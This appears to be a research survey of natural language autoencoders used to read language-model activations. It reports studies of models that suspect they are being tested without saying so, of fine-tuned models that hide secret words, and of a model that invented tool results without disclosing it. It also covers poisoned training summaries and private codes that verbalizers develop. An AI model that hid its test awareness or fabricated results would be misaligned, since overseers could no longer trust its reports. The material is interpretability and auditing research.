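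Because nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that suspicion. They explained activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader look for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one explanation. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

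- **Tests and real use:** The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.
- **Steering:** The researchers added or subtracted a vector that represented the difference between a prompt about being tested and a matched control. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
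- **Realism:** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

An explainer that ignored the activations it was given could not have produced these differences, because its prompt was the same throughout. The steering result is especially good evidence that the explanations depend on the activations, although an added vector may be easier to read than the model's ordinary activations.

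The evidence that the explanations report a suspicion is weaker. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to all three manipulations. One explanation that counted as aware described the text as consistent with the "swebench task format". The verbalizer could have recovered the format from the activation and then itself recognised the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such inferences less likely from one activation than from a full transcript, but they call this speculation.

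The percentages also depend on the counting rule, under which one flagged explanation out of 50 is enough for a transcript to count as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. A rate of 26% requires flags on only about 0.6% of explanations. The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the explanations showed awareness less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because few of the 50 tokens were near the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

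### The case for reading themes

Details are often wrong, so Anthropic advises users to look for themes in the explanations and to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

The best example is an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses, and they found such data when they searched for it.

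They also counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. For each transcript, the explanations repeatedly named the language of the coming answer and rarely named other foreign languages. This works like a swap test, because a verbalizer that mentioned Russian regardless of its input would have mentioned it for all five.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

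The researchers also argue that unprompted themes are better evidence than answers to questions. An activation oracle asked whether a user is Russian can guess from the question, while an NLA's fixed prompt contains no such hint. This is an advantage, although the verbalizer still has a prior from its warm start.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check an explanation of ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data. But when the explanation concerns a hidden objective in a deployed model, there may be nothing to check it against, and the user has only the themes.

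### A sentence about Carthage

A verbalizer that learns its style from Claude's summaries might also learn its claims from them. Zhang and Turner tested this by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changing only the warm-start summaries.

First, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of that stage.

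They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, mostly through metaphors, so that it would be harder to remove. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. When training ended after 780 iterations, two explanations in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed admiration.

For the third experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. In summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft began in medieval Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the explanations of 1,000 new texts claim by claim. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows what is true of the model's computation.

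| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the verbalizer's explanations, after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Denamganaï cites this experiment as a case of good reconstruction with poor explanations. The two verbalizers' final scores differ by only 0.02, but one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training also made the ordinary verbalizer less accurate as its reconstruction improved.

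Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and so did the trained verbalizers. That word matters a great deal for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the 0.68 may come from naming the last word correctly, in claims that the judge marked as false for other reasons. If so, the FVE is still a poor guide to whether the rest of the explanation is true.

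A quick follow-up experiment first trained a verbalizer to repeat the last 64 tokens of the text instead of summarizing it. This verbalizer also ended with an FVE of 0.67. Its quotations were mostly invented, but they were often on the right subject and usually ended with the right word. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook.

These results come from one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Anthropic's pair for Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.752 on its training mix, according to the model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*. Larger models may also produce more accurate explanations. Zhang and Turner report that the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, with an FVE of 0.61, was 64% accurate for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Neither comparison is exact, because the judges and the activations used to calculate FVE were different. But a higher FVE clearly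 did not mean more accurate explanations.

### Why fixed phrases disappear and false details remain

A sentence that appears in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information about the activation. Zhang and Turner limited explanations to 150 tokens, so the sentence about Carthage also took up tokens that could have gone to words related to the activation. Removing it increased the reward by more than it increased the KL penalty.

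Some fixed features remain, such as the bold headings that the Claude verbalizers kept from their warm start, perhaps because headings take up little space and the penalty favours them. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small length penalty shortened explanations by 28% without lowering the FVE. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, but ordinary training may also leave in words that are unnecessary for reconstruction.

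False claims are different because they can vary with the activation. Suppose that a yes/no fact moves activations by +a or −a along some direction, equally often, and that the verbalizer reports the fact correctly with probability p. After a "yes", the reconstructor's best estimate along that direction is

pa − (1 − p)a = (2p − 1)a,

and the report reduces the average squared error by (2p − 1)²a². A verbalizer that is right 90% of the time achieves 64% of the possible reduction, and so does one that is right 10% of the time. One that is always wrong does as well as one that is always right. Only a report that is unrelated to the fact, such as a constant "yes", contributes nothing.

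Most false claims are not simple reversals, but they can still identify the text. The sentence about Portuguese fishing villages gets the origin of *arpilleras* wrong, but it shows that the text is about them. A reconstructor can learn to use the subject and ignore the rest.

If a verbalizer learns to make false claims during its warm start, the KL penalty helps preserve them. To become accurate, the verbalizer would have to write sentences that were unlikely after the warm start, which raises the penalty. The reward makes up for this only if the true sentences also improve the reconstruction.

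## July to October 2026: testing explanations claim by claim

A reconstruction score applies to a whole explanation, so a paragraph with a dozen claims can score well even if most of them contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Anthropic used this standard when it announced NLAs, calling an explanation "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already deleted claims one at a time to see how much each one mattered. From July 2026, other researchers developed further tests of individual claims.

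### Changing one claim and reconstructing again

Dingeto audited the verbalizer and reconstructor that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The audit has four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of an activation v, and the reconstructor turns z into an estimate r(z). Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between r(z) and v, measured from the mean activation.
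2. The same calculation with mismatched activations gives a floor, the similarity to expect by chance. The score is s(z) = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor), so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
3. A language model rewrites the explanation so that one specific claim becomes a false alternative and everything else stays the same. Dingeto calls this a flip.
4. The reconstructor reads the edited explanation z′. The claim counts as grounded if the drop s(z) − s(z′) exceeds a threshold.

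The original explanations scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model made valid edits only 68% of the time, and most of its invalid edits also rewrote text around the claim. This extra rewriting made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto switched to a model whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

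The true share of grounded claims is probably higher than 2%, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the reconstruction score identified the topic only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims equally often, a measured share of 2.1% would mean a true share of about 7.5%, and 4.2% would mean 15%. These estimates are rough because the control tested topics rather than details and used a different kind of edit.

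Small effects are one reason for the low sensitivity. Suppose a yes/no fact accounts for 0.5% of an activation's squared length and the reconstruction is otherwise perfect. Reversing the fact lowers the cosine from 1 to 1 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.99, a drop too small to meet any of the three thresholds. A detail that an explanation mentions several times could also look ungrounded if the edit changed only one mention.

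The test also measures how the reconstructor uses a claim, not how the verbalizer arrived at it. If the verbalizer reads a name correctly from the activation but the reconstructor ignores the name, swapping the vector would reveal that the name depends on the activation, but flipping the claim would not.

Even so, other evidence suggests that many details were never available to the verbalizer. Linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking all the content words lowered it to 0.04. The masking result is weaker support because masking removes the topic words along with the names and numbers. It shows that the reconstructor depends on the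 explanation's content, but it doesn't show which part of the content matters.

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for writing clauses that mattered for the reconstruction. The reward went up, but the change in the share of grounded claims was within the margin of error. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

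### False words that carry information

It is hard to know what an activation contains when the model is reading web text. Dingeto therefore trained small language models on stories generated from a template, in which a named character visits a place with an object, does something and finds something. The activation came from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and the ending. It could not contain the activity or the ending, because the generator chose them independently of the earlier details.

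In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. She later juggled and found a bead. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, later painted and found a shell. This explanation scored 0.94, although only the name was right. The next table shows what happened when Dingeto flipped each word.

| Word in the explanation | True? | Drop in the score | Grounded at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
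| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| shell | No | 0.00 | No |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and hardly used the true one. "Paint" had the largest effect, even though the activation could not have contained the activity. The word presumably carried other information about the story. Dingeto calls such wording a private code, a convention that the verbalizer and reconstructor develop by training together. The code can develop without intent because reconstruction rewards any consistent use of a word.

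Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Three runs used these stories, and two used a similar template about a marketplace. The share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

An independent reconstructor can expose a private code. It is trained to turn descriptions into activations without any explanations from the pair under test, so it can't learn their conventions. When Dingeto repeated the flips with one, the grounded share of the coded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse at its task. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave almost the same results.

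Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In the story experiments, new verbalizers then reported those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were true, compared with 6% without the extra training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance and requires access to the target's training. The paper also reports that people who edit explanations to deceive can largely avoid a penalty from the reconstruction score.

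### An independent reader for the released models

The story experiments used small models and a tiny vocabulary, so they don't show whether the released verbalizers use private codes. Denamganaï tested the verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B by giving each model's reconstructor the other model's explanations.

For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true description and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. The reconstructor converted the explanation and every description into vectors, and the test ranked the descriptions by how close their vectors were to the explanation's. The test never used one model's reconstructor to predict the other's activations, because Qwen and Gemma activations are not directly comparable.

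Rivals can give themselves away by their wording, so Denamganaï repeated the ranking with an explanation from another conversation. If A is the share of rivals ranked below the true description and A₀ is that share with the wrong explanation, the gain is

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

It is 0 when the right explanation is no better than the wrong one, and 1 when the ranking is perfect.

Gemma's reconstructor gained at least as much as Qwen's on Qwen's explanations. It did better than Qwen's on Gemma's explanations, at least when the true description kept its original wording. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that the Gemma pair shares a private convention. But Gemma's reconstructor may simply be better at interpreting English, since it did at least as well as Qwen's on both sets of explanations.

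The main result is that every reader had trouble with the details, and private codes can't explain this. Reconstructors could identify which conversation an explanation came from, but they gained little at separating the true description from its close rivals. A separate language model, reading the explanations as a person would, gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, it gained 92% to 100%.

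Denamganaï points out that training never rewards an explanation for ruling out a similar but false description. Dingeto's probes suggest another reason. Each explanation covered a single activation near the end of a conversation, and many details may have been missing from that activation.

### Separate judges for usefulness, support and writing

An explanation can be useful even if many of its claims are wrong. Lek and colleagues therefore scored three qualities separately, giving each judge, a language model, only the material it needed:

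- **Usefulness:** the judge receives an explanation and a question, but not the original text. It answers questions about the text, picks the real continuation from ten candidates, or predicts whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification.
- **Source support:** the judge receives the text and the explanation, splits the explanation into claims, and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. It leaves out claims about future text or hidden computation.
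- **Writing:** the judge receives only the explanation and counts unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were useful and unreliable at the same time.

| Target model | Questions about the text | Choice of continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of explanation taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
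| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An "unsupported" claim does not follow from the text, but it may still be true. The high scores for choosing a continuation may require little more than the right topic.

To find out whether explanations contain more than the topic, Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs of similar texts, each with a question that the two texts answer differently. As in the example of Alice and Bob, each text serves as a hard negative for the other. If y is the correct answer, z the right explanation and z′ the explanation of the other text, the hard-negative separation is

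log [p(y | z) / p(y | z′)],

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer. An explainer that always reversed Alice and Bob would score below zero, so the measure rewards being correct as well as being specific.

The separation is the sum of two parts, with p(y) as the probability without any explanation:

log [p(y | z) / p(y)] + log [p(y) / p(y | z′)].

The first part measures how much the right explanation helps, and the second how much the wrong one hurts. Each question has two possible answers, and without an explanation the judge was at chance, or 50%. If the right explanation raises the probability of the correct answer to 90% and the wrong one lowers it to 10%, the two parts are 0.59 and 1.61 nats. Help cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while harm has no upper limit. Lek and colleagues found that harm made up most of the separation, but this is expected even when both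 explanations are equally good. Help alone reached 0.31 to 0.49 nats late in training, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to between 68% and 82%.

Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B. Within a few hundred updates, the total separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4, so the explanations became more specific. They also became less reliable, since an index of confabulation rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models.

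These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, for two reasons. The index gives equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects, so bad writing accounts for part of the rise. Also, any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

Still, the share of unsupported claims rose. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner had also seen the share of claims judged plausible fall during training on Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant share of false claims for the Claude models. The models, judges and texts all differed, so it is unclear why the trends disagree.

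### Why reconstruction rewards only the average

Lek and colleagues also identified a kind of information that ordinary reconstruction cannot reward. Their NLAs scale activations and reconstructions to length 1. For an activation v and a reconstruction u,

‖v − u‖² = 2 − 2 v · u.

Many activations may lead to the same explanation z. Let m(z) be their average. The expected error of the reconstruction is then

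E[‖v − u‖² | z] = 2 − 2 m(z) · u.

The best u points in the same direction as m(z), which gives an error of 2 − 2‖m(z)‖. This error depends on the activations only through their average, m(z), so two explanations with the same average get the same expected reward from the best reconstructor, even if one narrows down the activation much further.

If an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, the average is zero and the error without an explanation is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, so it carries one bit of information, but right and left still cancel out and the error remains 2. "Right or up" also carries one bit, yet its average has length 0.71 and the error falls to 0.59. The proof shows that the reward can miss information in an explanation, but real activations are unlikely to cancel so exactly, and the proof doesn't establish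 how often this happens.

Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

x = a v + b ε,

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to work out which part of x is noise. If x lies between right and up, it cannot tell which one was the original, but "horizontal" rules out up. The explanation now reduces the error even though it leaves the average unchanged.

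The verbalizer's reward is

−½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ,

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ = ln(a²/b²) measures how strong the activation is relative to the noise. The integral runs from almost pure noise (λ = −8) to an almost clean activation (λ = 8). At both extremes, the explanation makes little difference to the estimate of the noise, so most of the useful signal comes from between them. With ideal reconstructors, "horizontal" earns about 0.69 nats more than no explanation, which matches the one bit that it carries.

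The next table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained. Each cell gives the ordinary result, then the Flow-NLA result.

| Target model | Questions about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7%, 80.3% | 83.7%, 71.9% | 1.63, 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2%, 83.8% | 77.8%, 60.8% | 1.38, 0.89 |
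| Apertus v1.5 8B | 77.5%, 78.4% | 81.3%, 72.8% | 1.50, 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and was about as useful overall, although it was 2 to 4 points worse at predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus. Even in its best result, three in five claims were unsupported.

The reason for the improvement is also unclear. The new reward does not check claims against the text, and consistently swapping Alice and Bob might still not lower it. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between their runs may have contributed.

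### Identifying a state without explaining it

All of these tests check claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned with claims about what an activation does. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim identifies the activation, and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second characterizes the activation's role. If the second claim doesn't improve the reconstruction, deleting it doesn't lower the reward. If it does, the reward still depends on how close it brings the estimate to the activation, not on whether it is true.

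Their example of a proper test is a 2025 experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 by Lindsey and colleagues. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The claim that the model reached Austin by way of Texas predicted that the answer would change, and that prediction could have been wrong. A reconstruction score involves no such prediction. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first points to the step in the model's reasoning.

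The edits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are the best evidence against this argument. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation changed the rhyme, and changing "rewarded" to "penalized" made odd numbers more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that an edited word only directs the reconstructor to another region of activation space. The steering that followed tested the claim, but the reconstruction score did not, since it would have been just as high for a false description of the same region.

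They are right about the score, but the edits show that the reconstructor gave these particular words something close to their ordinary meaning. The edits are weaker evidence that the original claim was true, because a vector that adds "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit".

Replacing the activation is a closer test than adding to it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with one reconstructed from the edited explanation, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The plan may have been spread over several tokens or stored at another layer. On Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The evidence that the chosen activation held a planned rhyme is therefore stronger for Haiku 3.5 than for Opus 4.6.

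Rather than rejecting NLAs, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a claim about the activation's role and reconstructing the activation from the edited explanation. If the reconstruction does not change, the claim remains unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This combines Dingeto's flips with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering. Based on Dingeto's figures, most specific claims about the text would fail at the reconstruction step, but nobody knows whether claims about an activation's role would do better.

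They also propose treating the error rate for claims that researchers can check as a minimum for those they cannot. Lek and colleagues' results would put that minimum above 75% for the four released models if every unsupported claim counted as an error. That may be too pessimistic, because a verbalizer could be better at describing a model's plans than at recalling names, but there is no evidence yet of such a difference.

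### Grounded or ungrounded, true or false

Dingeto flips a claim to test whether the reconstructor uses it, and compares the claim with the text to test whether it is true. Neither check can replace the other. All the examples in the table except "forest" come from the explanation of Mia's story. "Forest" comes from an explanation of the same story produced after Dingeto trained the target model to keep its facts readable.

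| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The reconstructor uses the claim, and a reader who takes it literally is right ("forest"). | The claim carries information, but a reader who takes it literally is wrong ("market"). If an independent reconstructor cannot use it either, it is probably a private code. If it can, the claim may be a wrong detail that still points to the right topic. |
| **Ungrounded** | The verbalizer may have guessed, or it may have read the fact from the activation while the reconstructor ignored it ("Mia"). Swapping the activation can help to tell these cases apart. | The claim is probably an invention that reconstruction does not penalize ("shell"). |

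## August to November 2026: whether explanations report what the text does not show

Checking an explanation's claims against the text can expose false ones, but it cannot show that the explanation adds information. In late 2026, several groups tested for this directly, some with questions that a weak reader answers badly from the text and others with facts that the text does not contain.

### Who should read the text?

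Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B has but can't or won't state. They chose attributes that help a model predict the next word but that a chat assistant rarely has reason to mention: a blogger's age group, the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920, and an essayist's native language (one of nine). They removed documents that revealed the answer. Qwen3-8B answered better from explanations of its activations than from the documents, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone.

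A short argument shows what such a gain can mean. Let y be a fact about the author, x the text and e the explanation. With the target's weights fixed, the text determines the activation, so the explanation depends on y only through x, and

I(y; e | x) = 0.

A perfect reader who has the text and knows everything the target learned in training would gain nothing from the explanation. Qwen3-8B's improvement therefore shows how much of the evidence in the text the model fails to use when asked directly.

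The right reader for the baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that Qwen3-8B's activations hold something it doesn't report, Qwen3-8B itself should read the text, as it did here. If the claim is that explanations help an auditor, the reader should be the best model the auditor could use instead of the explanations. Opus 4.8 leaves little room for improvement on book periods and native languages, and somewhat more on bloggers' ages, which are also harder for it to infer. If the target is the most capable model available, it should be the reader for both claims.

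Neither comparison shows that the activation, rather than the verbalizer's training, accounts for the result. The verbalizer first learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes on 100,000 web documents, and it may have learned from them to remark on dated prose or non-native English. Adding a third reader, a copy of Qwen3-8B with the same training but given the text instead of the activation, would separate the two effects. In Bauer and colleagues' early comparison of this kind, such a copy did about as well as an activation oracle. Qwen3-8B also received eight explanations for each of four to eight positions, or 32 to 64 per document, so errors in individual explanations could average out.

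### Secrets that only the weights contain

Two models that read the same text can produce different activations, so an explanation may reveal a fact about the target's weights that no reader could find in the text. The secret word that some models have is one such fact, and activation oracles had already recovered some of these words.

Torrielli and colleagues made copies of four open models that hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. They explained these copies with the verbalizers that Anthropic had released for the original models, without training the verbalizers further. The hidden word appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts, but it appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions.

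The replies contain hints, so a verbalizer could guess some of these words from the text. Positions in the prompt give stronger evidence, because all three copies of a model read the same tokens there.

| Base model | Own word, whole transcript | Own word, prompt only | Another copy's word, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
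| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Guessing from the prompt alone would produce "moon" equally often for all three copies, so neither guessing nor text inversion can explain the gap between the last two columns.

This makes a secret word a good positive control, a case where a working explainer should succeed. It is also an easy case, because fine-tuning puts one concept into the activations at many positions, whatever the prompt, while a passing suspicion or plan might affect only a few positions.

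The explanations also did not mention that the model was hiding anything. At one position in the prompt, the explanation for the "moon" copy of Gemma 3 12B described a quiz with trivia about the moon. The prompt only asked for a secret word, so a claim-by-claim check against the text would count this description as a confabulation, even though it contains the secret word an auditor would want to find.

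### Subtracting the original model

Another way to remove the text's contribution is to subtract it, as in the misalignment audit of activation oracles. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same prompt and passed the verbalizer the difference

Δ = v(fine-tuned) − v(original).

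The experiments used 20 secret words per base model and neutral prompts, such as a request for a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse. The verbalizers recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models, and often did best at positions before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the markers around it. A language model reads from left to right, so activations at those positions are the same for every user prompt. The verbalizers therefore had no user text to invert there, and the fine-tuned model did not have to write any tokens.

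These hit rates need a control for words that the verbalizers produce by default. A test counted as a success if any of four explanations contained the secret word, so a word that appears by default in 10% of explanations would pass 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked every copy's explanations for every other copy's word. "Book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up often for all copies, so recovering "book" from the copy that hides it is weak evidence. Most other words came up much more often for the copy that hid them than for the others.

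The researchers also continued training two verbalizers on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven words not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B's verbalizer named the right word 35.8% of the time on average, up from 9.2%. It named most wrong words less than 2% of the time, so it had not just learned to list nouns. Gemma 3 12B's verbalizer improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

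Broader changes were harder to identify. The researchers also tested three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one fine-tuned on risky financial advice, one on bad medical advice and one on extreme sports. An agent read the output of each tool and described what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 with the verbalizer, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that combines several readings of the same difference. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The verbalizer's explanations usually opened with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the agent tended to mistake the format for the main finding.

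### Rewarding claims that are true of the text

Bazzani and Mossing added a vector for one of 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while the model read unrelated web documents. They then checked whether explanations of the later activations mentioned the concept. As with the secret words, a verbalizer that only recovered the text would fail, because the text does not contain the concept.

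They then tried to reduce false claims by training the fully trained verbalizers for 50 more steps, in which Opus 4.8 also scored each explanation from 1 to 9. Opus compared the claims with the text and with four continuations written by the target. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the score. The extra training made the explanations substantially more accurate, but they mentioned the injected concepts less often.

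One possible reason is that the verbalizer learned to describe the text instead of the activation. If the document is about taxes and the injected concept is volcanoes, a remark about volcanoes is wrong about the text, even though it correctly reports what the researchers added. The extra training included no injected vectors, so it never penalized a correct report of one, but it may have taught the verbalizer to leave out anything that fits badly with the surrounding text. Explanations often present such content as part of the text, as in the trivia about the moon, so the exemption for claims about inner states would not cover it.

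However, Bazzani and Mossing saw no meaningful decline on their other tests, which included secret words. If the verbalizer had stopped reporting anything absent from the text, its performance on secret words should have declined too. It may instead have become less likely to report weak or unusual signals. Some of the earlier successes could also have been accidental, since explanations full of invented details will sometimes mention the right concept. Comparing how often the concepts came up without an injection, before and after the extra training, would test this.

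When the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations became vague. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The verbalizer trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but also less specific.

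### Swapping the state while keeping the candidates

A verbalizer's prompt and prior shape its whole answer, so their contribution is hard to separate from the activation's. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) separates the two by proposing possible answers in one step and choosing among them in another. Its method, Concept Lens, ranks short phrases rather than writing free text.

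In one example, the target has to complete a sentence with the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it presumably has to identify the object as a black hole first. Concept Lens uses the text and some clues from the activation to list candidates such as "black hole". It then derives a vector for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the activation.

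The list alone proves little. When Gong and colleagues had the models propose concepts from the text, without any clue from the activation, the right one was on the list 43% to 71% of the time. They therefore tested the ranking separately:

1. They took two sentences that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts.
2. They merged the two lists of candidates and kept the list and all the candidates' vectors fixed.
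3. They ranked the candidates once with the activation from the right sentence and once with the activation from the other one.

Llama 3.1 8B ranked the correct concept in the top ten 71.1% of the time with the right activation and 1.0% of the time with the swapped one. Across all five models, the ranges were 61% to 88% and 1% to 11%, respectively. A merged list had at most 50 candidates, so a random ranking would have put the correct concept in the top ten at least 20% of the time. Results with the swapped activation were worse than chance because the models ranked the other sentence's concepts higher.

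This is strong evidence of dependence on the activation, because nothing else changed. But the test covered only the 98 to 204 pairs, out of 1,200, for which both lists already contained the right concept. It also doesn't show whether the method adds anything to what the text shows, because the swapped activation comes from a different sentence and most readers could work out "black hole" from the original.

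In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether the target uses the concept by removing one concept's vector from the activation and adding the other's. The other sentence's answer then entered the target's ten most likely next tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. A reader of the text could infer the concept but could not tell that the target relied on it.

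### Predicting what a change to the prompt would do

An auditor often wants to know why a model did something. The text shows what the model read and wrote, but not which part of the prompt caused the behavior. That depends on the model's weights, so an explanation could in principle help even someone who reads the text perfectly.

Bazzani and Mossing tested this with misleading hints. Qwen3-8B read 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then a question with a wrong option marked. Bazzani and Mossing collected 438 cases in which the hint had changed a correct answer to the marked one and 438 in which Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer with or without the hint. Opus 4.8 then read an explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had mattered. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and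 none of their changes to the verbalizer helped much.

Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test checked whether explanations reveal that a model knows it is making something up. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some explanations mentioned "mock license records" or "fake wallet audit results". The same finding appeared for only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. But the full transcript showed that the tool had failed, so the verbalizer may have recovered that fact and inferred for itself that the result was invented. Results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare verbalizers.

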